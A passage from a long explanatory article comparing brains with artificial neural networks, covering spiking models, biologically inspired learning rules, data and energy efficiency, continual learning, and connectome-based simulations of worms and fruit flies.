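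Spiking's disadvantage looks larger when measured in computing power. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the spiking model's loss is still slightly worse than that of an ordinary RWKV trained with less than a third as much computation, or a transformer trained with a tenth as much. But the extra loss from spiking shrank by about 0.075 for every tenfold increase in computation. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear at around 10²² FLOP. Saunders and colleagues didn't test this, and their largest spiking model used only 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

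Much larger spiking models exist, but their makers usually start from an ordinary model that someone else has trained. *Plug-and-Play Spiking Operators* (2026) converts versions of Meta's Llama with up to 70 billion parameters. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a 5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The new model kept more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's average performance on general tests, and representing its signals as spikes lowered performance by only 0.69%. This shows that spikes can carry a capable model's signals, but not that spiking would have helped the model become capable, because the original acquired most of its abilities through ordinary training.

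To scale up, researchers also had to remove some of the biology again. Pan and colleagues explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, so researchers simplify them, for example by leaving out the abrupt reset after each spike.

Even the energy saving depends on the conditions. *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing* (2025) reports that spiking networks are generally about ten times as energy-efficient as ordinary ones, based on addition using less energy than multiplication. But moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic, and a spiking network fetches a weight from memory every time a spike arrives, while an ordinary network normally fetches it once per calculation.

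*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) included these costs and compared spiking networks with ordinary ones that use equally precise signals. With five time steps on typical brain-inspired hardware, the spiking network used less energy only if its units spiked less than 5.7% of the time. In the language models that Saunders and colleagues trained, the share of units that spiked rose towards 36%. The figures come from different designs, but they suggest that spikes alone don't guarantee that a network saves much energy.

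### Adding timing

The Japanese company Sakana AI put back a different part of the biology. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's network, which goes through a series of internal steps even when the input is a still picture. Each unit keeps a short history of its recent inputs and processes that history with its own small network, so its output depends on how those inputs have changed over time.

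The machine bases its answer on which units rise and fall together. For each pair it measures, it multiplies the two units' outputs at each step and adds up the products. If both units output 1, 0, 1, the total is 2. If one outputs 1, 0, 1 and the other outputs 0, 1, 0, the total is 0, even though the units are almost as active. The full calculation also gives recent steps more weight, by an amount learned for each pair during training.

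On ImageNet, the machine scored 72.5%, well below the best spiking networks. Darlow and colleagues say they weren't trying to set a record. The result also depends heavily on an ordinary image network, which processes each picture before the new part of the machine receives it.

The machine did better on mazes. Given a picture of a maze 39 squares wide, it had to list up to 100 moves from the start towards the exit. It was accurate even on long routes, but the best of several LSTM networks began to fail after about 20 moves. The LSTMs had more parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

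This gain in accuracy, on a task that requires a sequence of steps, is probably the best evidence here that timing matters. But the researchers could not get the LSTMs to train well, and they did not test a transformer. Solving a maze is also very different from the work that people do with leading AI models, so it is too early to say whether the design would help with that.

### Does the brain use backpropagation?

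All of these networks except MothNet learn by some form of backpropagation. Backpropagation uses each weight twice, which is one reason to doubt that a brain could do it. If a connection with a weight of 0.8 carries a signal forward, the error has to be multiplied by the same 0.8 on its way back. A brain would need a second connection for the error and some way to keep the two strengths equal.

Errors in an artificial network are also exact positive or negative numbers, and sending them back through the network does not change its activity. In the brain, feedback connections carry spikes, which change the activity of the neurons that receive them.

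*Backpropagation and the Brain* (Lillicrap et al., 2020) argues that the brain could still do something similar to backpropagation. Its forward and backward connections may not need matching strengths. Earlier work by Lillicrap and others found that a network can learn even when errors travel back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually adjust to suit them.

They also propose that neurons represent errors as changes in their activity. For example, a neuron in the visual system might fire 10 times a second when an animal first sees an object. Feedback from areas with more information about the right answer then raises this to 12. The increase of two is the error signal, and it strengthens the neuron's active synapses. The change in each synapse depends only on how active its input is and how the neuron's own activity has changed.

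This remains a hypothesis about the brain, and learning rules of this kind have not worked well on difficult tasks. Bartunov and colleagues (2018), including Lillicrap and Geoffrey Hinton, tested several of these rules in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* and found that the rules did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

In *Inferring Neural Activity before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning beyond Backpropagation*, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain learns in a better way than backpropagation. They think neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. In backpropagation, the weights change first and new activity follows.

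In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it smells the salmon as usual. The bear should change its expectation about the sound but not about the smell.

For example, suppose that in a small network "river" activates one middle unit, which activates "sound" and "smell", and all the weights and activities are 1. The correct output for sound then changes to 0, while the correct output for smell stays at 1. With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers two weights to 0.9, the one from river to the middle unit and the one from the middle unit to sound. The sound output drops to 0.81, but the smell output also drops, to 0.9, even though it was already correct.

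Under the other rule, the middle unit first settles at the activity that best fits what the bear sees, hears and smells. That activity is two-thirds if the network minimises the sum of the squared mismatches. The weights then change to reduce the remaining mismatches, and the weight to smell goes up to compensate for the middle unit's lower activity. With a step size of 0.25, the expected sound again drops to 0.81, but the expected smell drops only to 0.97.

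Song and colleagues report that their rule learns better than backpropagation in several situations animals face, such as learning from few examples or in a changing environment. They also say it reproduces results from learning experiments on people and rats. But their networks were small, and the rule is slow on ordinary computers because the network's activity has to settle before each weight change.

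If Lillicrap and colleagues are right, artificial networks already have a good version of the brain's learning rule, whereas the view of Song and colleagues implies that they are missing something useful. So far, the evidence for the second view is mostly about how quickly and reliably a network learns. Neither view implies that a machine needs a biologically plausible rule, since a computer can store every weight exactly and use it as many times as necessary.

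### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

Some neuroscientists think artificial networks and brains process information in surprisingly similar ways. If the missing biological detail were essential, we might expect them to process it very differently.

The usual test is to show the same pictures to an animal and a network. For each neuron they record, researchers find a weighted sum of the network's units that matches the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then check whether the same sum predicts its responses to the others. Yamins and colleagues did this with monkeys in *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex* (2014). The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it tended to predict the neurons' responses, even though nobody had trained it to imitate them.

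*The Neural Architecture of Language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result for language. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity in people reading or listening. On some datasets, the best model predicted nearly all the variation in brain activity that any model could, given the noise in the recordings.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) objects that two systems can respond similarly to the same pictures for different reasons. In photographs, an object's shape usually goes together with its texture, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which one a system relies on, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other the same. People usually identify the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin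 as a cat, while many image networks classify it as an elephant. The paper argues that networks also fail to explain many other findings from controlled experiments on human vision. Some later models rely much more on shape, so the reliance on texture isn't a permanent limit of artificial networks.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) made a different criticism in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, which examines grid cells. These cells fire when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern. Earlier studies had reported that networks develop similar units when they learn to track their own position. Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks and found that most learned the task without developing these units. The units appeared only when researchers had made particular choices in advance about how the network had to report its position,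 so the researchers had partly built in the resemblance.

The language results have a similar weakness. Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined the data Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so two recordings from nearly the same moment look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers fit the weighted sum to one recording and test it on the other, the prediction will look good because the recordings were close in time. Feghhi and colleagues found that a measure of closeness in time, with no information about language, could beat the language models on this kind of test.

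More recent work gives a further reason not to treat prediction as a sign of similarity, since networks can evidently keep getting better at a task without becoming more like the brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) compared more than 600 image networks. As networks got larger and received more training, they kept getting better at matching the behaviour of people and monkeys, but their match with recorded neurons stopped improving.

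*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, also from 2025, describes a network that predicts activity in the visual cortex very well because researchers trained it directly on recordings. It improved on earlier models mainly because it had much more data. Changing parts of its design usually made a difference of less than 3%. So a network can predict the activity of neurons accurately without copying how they work.

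These criticisms weaken the claim that simple units lead to the same solutions as the brain, but they don't show that the solutions are worse. A network that recognises a cat by its fur works differently from a person and will make different mistakes. Finding out which is better requires testing how well each performs.

### Would more investment change the results?

A sceptic can reply that these comparisons are unfair. Companies have spent many billions of dollars on ordinary networks, and engineers have spent years improving their chips, software and training methods, while most biological designs come from small research groups. The computer scientist Sara Hooker described this kind of advantage in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that ideas sometimes win because they suit the available hardware and not because they are better.

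The experiments themselves provide evidence for this. He and colleagues did not try ImageNet because they estimated that a single pass through the training pictures would take a month on their chip. Today's chips are built to multiply large tables of numbers, which ordinary networks need but which helps little with neurons that compute only when spikes arrive. Small tests might also underestimate a design, as the shrinking disadvantage of spiking in language models suggests. Artificial networks themselves were unfashionable for decades before faster computers and larger datasets made them successful.

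The same history provides a partial answer. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin after training on two graphics cards made for video games. The large investments came after inexpensive demonstrations like this one. We might expect a biological feature that human-level intelligence depends on to give a clear advantage in some inexpensive test, but researchers have tried several biological features and haven't found one that ordinary networks need.

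This evidence isn't decisive, because a feature might help only in combination with others or only at large scale. But even if nobody has tested a design at scale, its failure to outperform others so far is still weak evidence against it. Someone who argues that human-level machines are far off because current ones lack dendrites or spikes needs to identify a task that machines can't learn without them, not just show that these features might help.

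## What do brains still do better than machines?

Brains learn from far less data than today's AI models, keep learning throughout life without losing most of what they know (continual learning), and run on far less power. The gap in learning is a real weakness of current machines, but the energy comparison is less one-sided, because a model can use less energy than a brain to write the same page of text. There is little evidence that brains have any of these advantages because artificial neurons are simple, and the strongest evidence for this concerns continual learning.

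### How much text does each need?

By a generous estimate, a child hears a million words a month, or about 156 million by the age of 13. The Chinese company Z.ai released the language model GLM-5 in February 2026. It trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark paper on database queries. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so GLM-5 trained on about 21 trillion words, about 140,000 times as many as the child hears. DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 70,000 times as many words as the child hears. Many companies keep secret how many tokens their best models trained on.

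Reading doesn't narrow the gap much. Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week adds only about 5 million words a year. A 20-year-old who has heard and read 300 million words has still taken in only about 1/70,000 as much text as GLM-5 was trained on.

However, the ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. GLM-5's training text covers far more subjects than any 13-year-old knows about, and a model that only had to chat like a teenager could manage with much less text. A child also learns from seeing, touching and trying things out, which a word count doesn't include.

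A company also has to train a model only once. In an October 2023 panel discussion recorded by the MIT research centre CBMM (2023), the Caltech professor Pietro Perona pointed out that one machine can pass on what it has learned to another as a batch of parameters. People can't do this, so every child has to learn from the beginning. If a company runs a million copies of a model, the training text comes to 21 million words per copy, much less than a teenager has heard.

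### Training on a child's share of text

A fairer test of learning is to give a model only as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023. Entrants can use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A rule added in 2025 lets a model that uses its full allowance go through the text only ten times.

One of the tests, BLiMP, has pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. An artificial network can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

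The small models did worse on tests of understanding, scoring below both Llama and people. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

Progress from year to year has been uneven. In 2025 the best new model in the 100-million-word track averaged 39.0 across all the tests. The organisers had retrained the previous year's winning design for comparison, and its best version averaged 43.5.

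Only leaderboard scores are available so far for the 2026 challenge, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) opened to Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their model led the 10-million-word leaderboard on 8 September with 42.25, ahead of 41.80 for the best model from another team. Each score averages nine tests with different scales, so these scores can't be compared with the 2025 figures. The team says an AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind their model, from reading the literature to running the experiments.

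The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. But they were trained on ten million words, which is only ten months of listening at the generous rate, and no one-year-old could answer these questions either. With 100 million words, the best English BLiMP score by 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

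One of the 2026 entries, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), took its idea from infants. Seven-month-old babies who have heard a few sequences like "la di la" can recognise the same pattern in syllables they have never heard. Ordinary attention is poorly suited to this because it brings in information about the particular earlier word. The paper adds a second kind of attention, which passes on a set of numbers describing how two words relate, plus a label that identifies the earlier word without describing it. In tests with 10 million words, these models were better at grammar than matched standard models, especially at making verbs agree with their subjects. The best version with 100 million words ranked sixth of 55 on the leaderboard.

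Brasoveanu and colleagues changed how information moves between units but kept the usual formula for the unit itself. The most effective 2025 entries also changed the architecture or the training objective. Engineers can therefore close at least part of the gap in sample efficiency without making the neuron more complicated. The rest is still unexplained, and these contests don't test whether more realistic neurons would reduce it.

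Richer data may also help. According to ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera on one boy's head. The network matched video frames with the words people were saying at the time, and it learned to link words to the right kinds of object. Evidently, a network with ordinary units can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience.

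### Does a child start with an advantage?

Evolution gives a child a head start that a network with random starting weights lacks. Geoffrey Hinton used a similar point on the CBMM panel to question whether people really learn more efficiently than networks. He said that researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and that the difference would be much smaller if they gave a new task to the undergraduate and a trained large language model. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

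Hinton's comparison is a fair measure of how quickly a trained model can adapt, but the model gets its prior knowledge from an enormous amount of text. Charpentier and colleagues found that in-context learning does not emerge reliably in models trained on BabyLM-sized datasets. They cite research showing that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. A child who hears a million words a month would need more than 150 years to hear that much.

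Evolution probably couldn't have given the child an equivalent amount of knowledge directly, either. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, two for each of its 3 billion letters. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about five bits, specifying all their strengths would take roughly 80,000 times that much information. Genes can still specify which kinds of cell connect, how synapses change and what feels rewarding, and a little information of this kind might save a learner a great deal of experience.

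Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks evolution explains only some of the difference between how people and AI models learn. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and he accepts that inherited abilities in vision and movement may be the reason. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably from little practice, though our ancestors had no use for either. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning.

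People may learn mathematics with abilities that evolution did supply, such as spatial reasoning, language and planning, which would weaken Sutskever's argument. He was also giving his judgment of current models, not reporting a measurement, and his company depends on there being a better method to find. He agreed that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding. His claim is about how much training they need and how well their skills carry over to new problems.

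Sutskever illustrated models' poor generalisation by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first, partly because companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. If so, some of the poor generalisation comes from the choice of data.

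The training method may also be at fault. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model works through a long task, receives a score at the end and uses that score to adjust every step it took. People often know much sooner that something has gone wrong. A chess player who loses a queen by mistake can learn from it before the game ends. Sutskever told Patel that an internal estimate of how well a task is going would make training more efficient, but that a model could learn the same things more slowly without it.

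He said human neurons might "do more compute than we think", which could make the brain's efficiency harder to match. But he offered no evidence for this, and he expects the main explanation to be a principle of machine learning, which he declined to describe.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

Machines may already learn better than brains on one measure, the amount of knowledge they store per connection. Hinton told the CBMM panel that digital networks can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". A human brain has roughly 130 to 1,300 times as many connections as GLM-5 has parameters (744 billion), yet a large language model can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages. Hinton's explanation is that such networks are "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that could not evolve because it takes too much energy.

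Nobody has measured how much knowledge a brain holds, and many of its connections handle sight, movement and other things that a language model doesn't do. But even if Hinton is right about storage, Sutskever can be right about generalisation, because a model has to fit a huge amount of experience into limited space, while a brain has plenty of space but has to make the most of limited experience. A learning method that is excellent at one of these tasks may be poor at the other. GLM-5 was trained on 38 tokens of text for every parameter, whereas a 13-year-old has heard about one word for every 600,000 synapses.

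Hinton's change of mind matters more to the argument about missing biology than his ranking of the two. He said he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but no longer really did. If networks of very simple units can store more per connection than a brain does, their simplicity isn't holding them back in that respect.

### Learning without forgetting

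Brains can adjust to a change after only a few experiences. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, host Doug Burger gives an example from a book by the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. If you fix a basement step that has always been a few inches too low, you nearly fall the next time you go down the stairs, you're slightly off balance the time after that, and by the fourth time you don't notice. Subutai Ahmad of Hawkins's company, Numenta, adds that the brain makes such changes without disturbing everything else it knows. A language model normally can't do this.

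A single artificial unit can show how new training damages earlier learning. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 0.5, so it correctly gives 1 when both inputs are 1. Then we train it to give 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Backpropagation lowers w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0. The unit now gets the new case right, but when both inputs are 1, it gives 0.5 instead of 1.

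Weights of 0 and 1 would handle both cases, and training that alternated between the two would find them. The unit forgets the old case because none of the new examples correct the damage. In a large network, each weight contributes to many abilities, so training only on new material can damage skills that seem unrelated. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the old data back in prevents much of it, but that soon becomes expensive with trillions of tokens.

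Companies mostly work around the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged and giving the model more text as input. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can take in 256,000 tokens at once, according to *CypherTurn*. That is about 190,000 words, or what a child hears in six days. Long contexts require a lot of computation because ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. In DeepSeek's V3.2 model, each token attends to only a limited selection of earlier ones, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

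External memory can hold much more than a prompt. A program saves notes or documents outside the model, searches them at the start of each task and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This works well for facts, such as what a customer asked for last month. It is less useful for skills that people learn through practice, because the notes can be incomplete, the search can miss them, and the model starts each task with the same parameters.

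Hinton told the CBMM panel that an intermediate solution could be "fast weights", which would change temporarily in response to what the network is doing, as some synapses do. He said the obstacle was hardware. Chips process many cases at once by applying the same weights to all of them, and they lose that efficiency if each case has its own weights.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tried to train a small BabyLM model directly to make better use of information from earlier in a passage. They hid more of the nearby clues during further training, while also training the model to keep its previous predictions on ordinary examples. They ran this twice from the same starting model, and both runs did better overall than ordinary continued training. But the gain on the leaderboard was small, from 42.02 to 42.25, and the method covered only one extra stage of training, whereas a person in a new job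 keeps learning for years.

Yang and colleagues also found that forgetting is easy to miss. In some controlled tasks, a model recovered its score on familiar examples, but that didn't guarantee it could apply the same skill to new ones. A company that only repeats its old tests after an update could therefore miss part of the damage.

Of the weaknesses of artificial networks, continual learning has the best evidence for a biological remedy. In experiments by Iyer and colleagues, simplified active dendrites helped a small network learn several tasks whose demands conflicted. Ahmad points to a larger structure, the cortical column. According to Numenta's theory, the cortex consists of about 100,000 columns that each build and constantly update their own model of the world, which would help keep changes local. But dendrites are only one possible remedy. Mixing in old data and preserving old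 predictions both reduce forgetting in networks of ordinary units, and the problem comes largely from how engineers train those networks.

### Energy

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. To compare whole tasks, suppose that servers and cooling double the power to 1,400 watts per chip. Suppose also that the chips reach half their peak speed in training but only a tenth when generating text, because they then spend much of the time waiting for data.

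GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes 80 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token. The table gives the resulting estimates and one for Grok 4 based on Epoch AI's figure for its training. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

| Activity | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 writes 1,000 words | 0.0004 |
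| A brain works for an hour | 0.02 |
| A brain works for 32 years | 5,600 |
| Z.ai trains GLM-5 | 5 million |
| xAI trains Grok 4 | 400 million |

Training Grok 4 took about as much energy as 70,000 brains use in 32 years. But if a person takes an hour to write 1,000 words, their brain uses about 50 times as much energy as GLM-5 uses to write the same amount. Spreading GLM-5's training energy over 10 billion answers adds only about 0.0005 kWh to each, so the model still uses much less than the brain. The advantage disappears if the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, since generating around 64,000 tokens takes as much energy as the brain uses in an hour.

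Total power use is high even when each task takes little energy, because companies run an enormous number of tasks. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 700,000 H100s would draw about a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains. Energy per task shows how efficiently machines think, but power grid planners need to know the total.

The simplicity of artificial neurons seems to explain little of the energy difference. On present chips, a more detailed neuron would need more arithmetic and therefore more power. Moving data and keeping every number exact each use a large share of the energy. According to Hinton, this precision has an advantage, because it lets many copies of a model behave identically on digital hardware. Analog chips, in which the weights are physical properties of the circuit, could save energy, but no two would be exactly alike.

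If electricity is cheap enough compared with labour, a machine could replace a person at a job while using far more power than a brain. A machine that drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is comparable to a modest American wage. At 1,000 times the brain's power, it would cost $2 an hour.

But this reasoning works better for one machine than for a large number of them. A million machines at 200 kilowatts each would need 200 gigawatts, about the output of 200 large nuclear reactors, and power stations take years to build. A robot that carries its own battery also can't draw close to 200 kilowatts for long, however cheap the electricity is.

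## How much does neuroscience know about how brains work?

Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of a worm and a fruit fly, and can predict a few simple behaviours from the fly's wiring. They still can't build a simulation that does everything a worm does, and they don't know which biological details it would need. They have mapped less than a millionth of the human brain in enough detail to see synapses. Both sides of the argument are therefore right that a great deal is still unknown, but researchers know much more about how neurons connect than about what the connections do.

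### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was the first animal whose nervous system biologists mapped completely. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The biologists' computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed microscope images. Their map, published in 1986, combined parts of five worms and showed about 5,000 synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly from one cell to another.

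Forty years later, this map still doesn't explain the worm's behaviour, partly because signals don't always follow the wiring. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Worm neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry such signals, and as of 2025 no simulation included them.

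Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much this matters for a simulation.

Projects to simulate the worm have taken very different approaches. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, combines the published wiring diagram with a model of the worm's muscles and body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it can't follow a smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed from the nervous system to the body but not back, so nothing that happened to the body could affect what the worm did next.

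BAAIWorm, from 2024, lets signals travel both ways. It simulates 136 of the neurons, dividing each into pieces less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and including 14 kinds of ion channel. Its body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. The only behaviour it reproduces is wriggling in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

Much of BAAIWorm's detail wasn't measured directly, so it could be wrong about much of the biology it includes. Its developers checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the properties of the other neurons from similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

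Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks that included no biological detail on recordings from 284 worms, to predict how a worm's neural activity would continue. The networks' predictions were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The errors shrank with more data, and if that trend continues, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### What a map of the fly shows

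The largest complete map by number of neurons covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The map includes 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that produced it. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 124 million synaptic connections.

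To make the map, the researchers cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a very thin layer and scanned again. Seven electron microscopes did this for 13 months. Software then traced the neurons through the images, and people corrected its mistakes.

The map still has gaps, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper. The software detected 312 million connections, but about 18% of its detections were wrong, and it missed about 19% of the real connections. The researchers knew the neurons at both ends of only 40.1% of the detected connections, or about 125 million, which is close to the published total. They are confident, however, that they found essentially all the neurons that could be traced.

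Even a perfect map would leave out much of what a simulation needs:

- It shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each one passes.
- It doesn't directly show whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. Software predicts this from the appearance of the synapses, which gives clues to the neurotransmitter.
- It doesn't show how long a signal takes to cross a synapse or how quickly the receiving neuron responds.
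- It doesn't show where neuromodulators spread or what they do there.
- It captures the wiring of a dead animal at one moment, so it can't show how synapses change during learning.

These gaps allow very different accounts of the same brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* explains that some researchers have traced the links in the fly's wiring and found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals can spread across the whole brain. The paper's own simulations of how activity spreads instead found small groups of neurons that have little effect outside the group. To find out which account is right, researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies and see how far the effects go.

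### Predicting feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much they could predict from wiring by simulating 127,400 neurons from an earlier map of a female fly's brain. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire model and gave every neuron the same threshold and response speed. One neuron's effect on another depended only on the number of synapses between them and the neurotransmitter that software had predicted for the first neuron. The researchers took almost all the other numbers from earlier work and chose only one themselves, the strength of a single synapse.

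A neuron in this model rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts. Under the model's equations, one spike through a connection of 100 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by at most about 4.3 millivolts, so it takes two spikes arriving together to make the neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, became active. It did in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

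The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e neurons would discourage feeding, though less strongly than neurons that detect bitterness. This was contrary to an earlier suggestion that they attract flies to low levels of salt. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in real flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often for weak sugar water but not for strong sugar water, as predicted.

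The second test was grooming. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger grooming. The first has 103 synapses onto it and the second has 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The second group also connects to three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1, so counting only its direct connections would overestimate its effect.

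Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% agreed with experiments. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from a test in which most answers were "no". The researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and checked whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Better evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would have an effect did have one. On the other 58 predictions, its accuracy was 84%.

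Several failures involved biology that the model leaves out. Its neurons fire only when something activates them, whereas many real neurons are active all the time. In a real fly, one inhibitory neuron can silence another and so release a third, but in the model the second neuron is often already inactive. The model also got a type of neuron called Usnea wrong. When the researchers blocked the production of neuropeptides in these cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea works mainly through neuropeptides.

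### Predicting what the fly sees

Seeing motion is harder to model because it requires comparing an image with one from a moment earlier. The result depends on how quickly each neuron responds, which the wiring doesn't show. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found the values missing from the wiring data by training a model network.

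Researchers built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections based on maps of the part of a fly's brain that processes vision. They fixed the pattern of connections and gave all neurons of the same type the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to adjust. They used backpropagation to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips, and did not train it on any recordings of brain activity.

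The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction was correct for all 32 types of neuron already known to respond more to either brightening or dimming light. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as the fly's main motion detectors.

The predictions depended on both the wiring and the training. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted which neurons prefer brighter light, but not which direction of motion the T4 and T5 neurons prefer. Networks built using only which types of neuron connect to each other, and not how the individual cells connect, made poor predictions even after training.

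The wiring and the task together did not always lead to one answer. For example, one kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 networks it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in the rest it had no preference. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct version performed only slightly better than the others. Recordings from a few real neurons would rule out the wrong versions much more reliably than task performance would.

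### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. Its video shows the simulated fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the emulation "a copy of a biological brain", according to Futurism.

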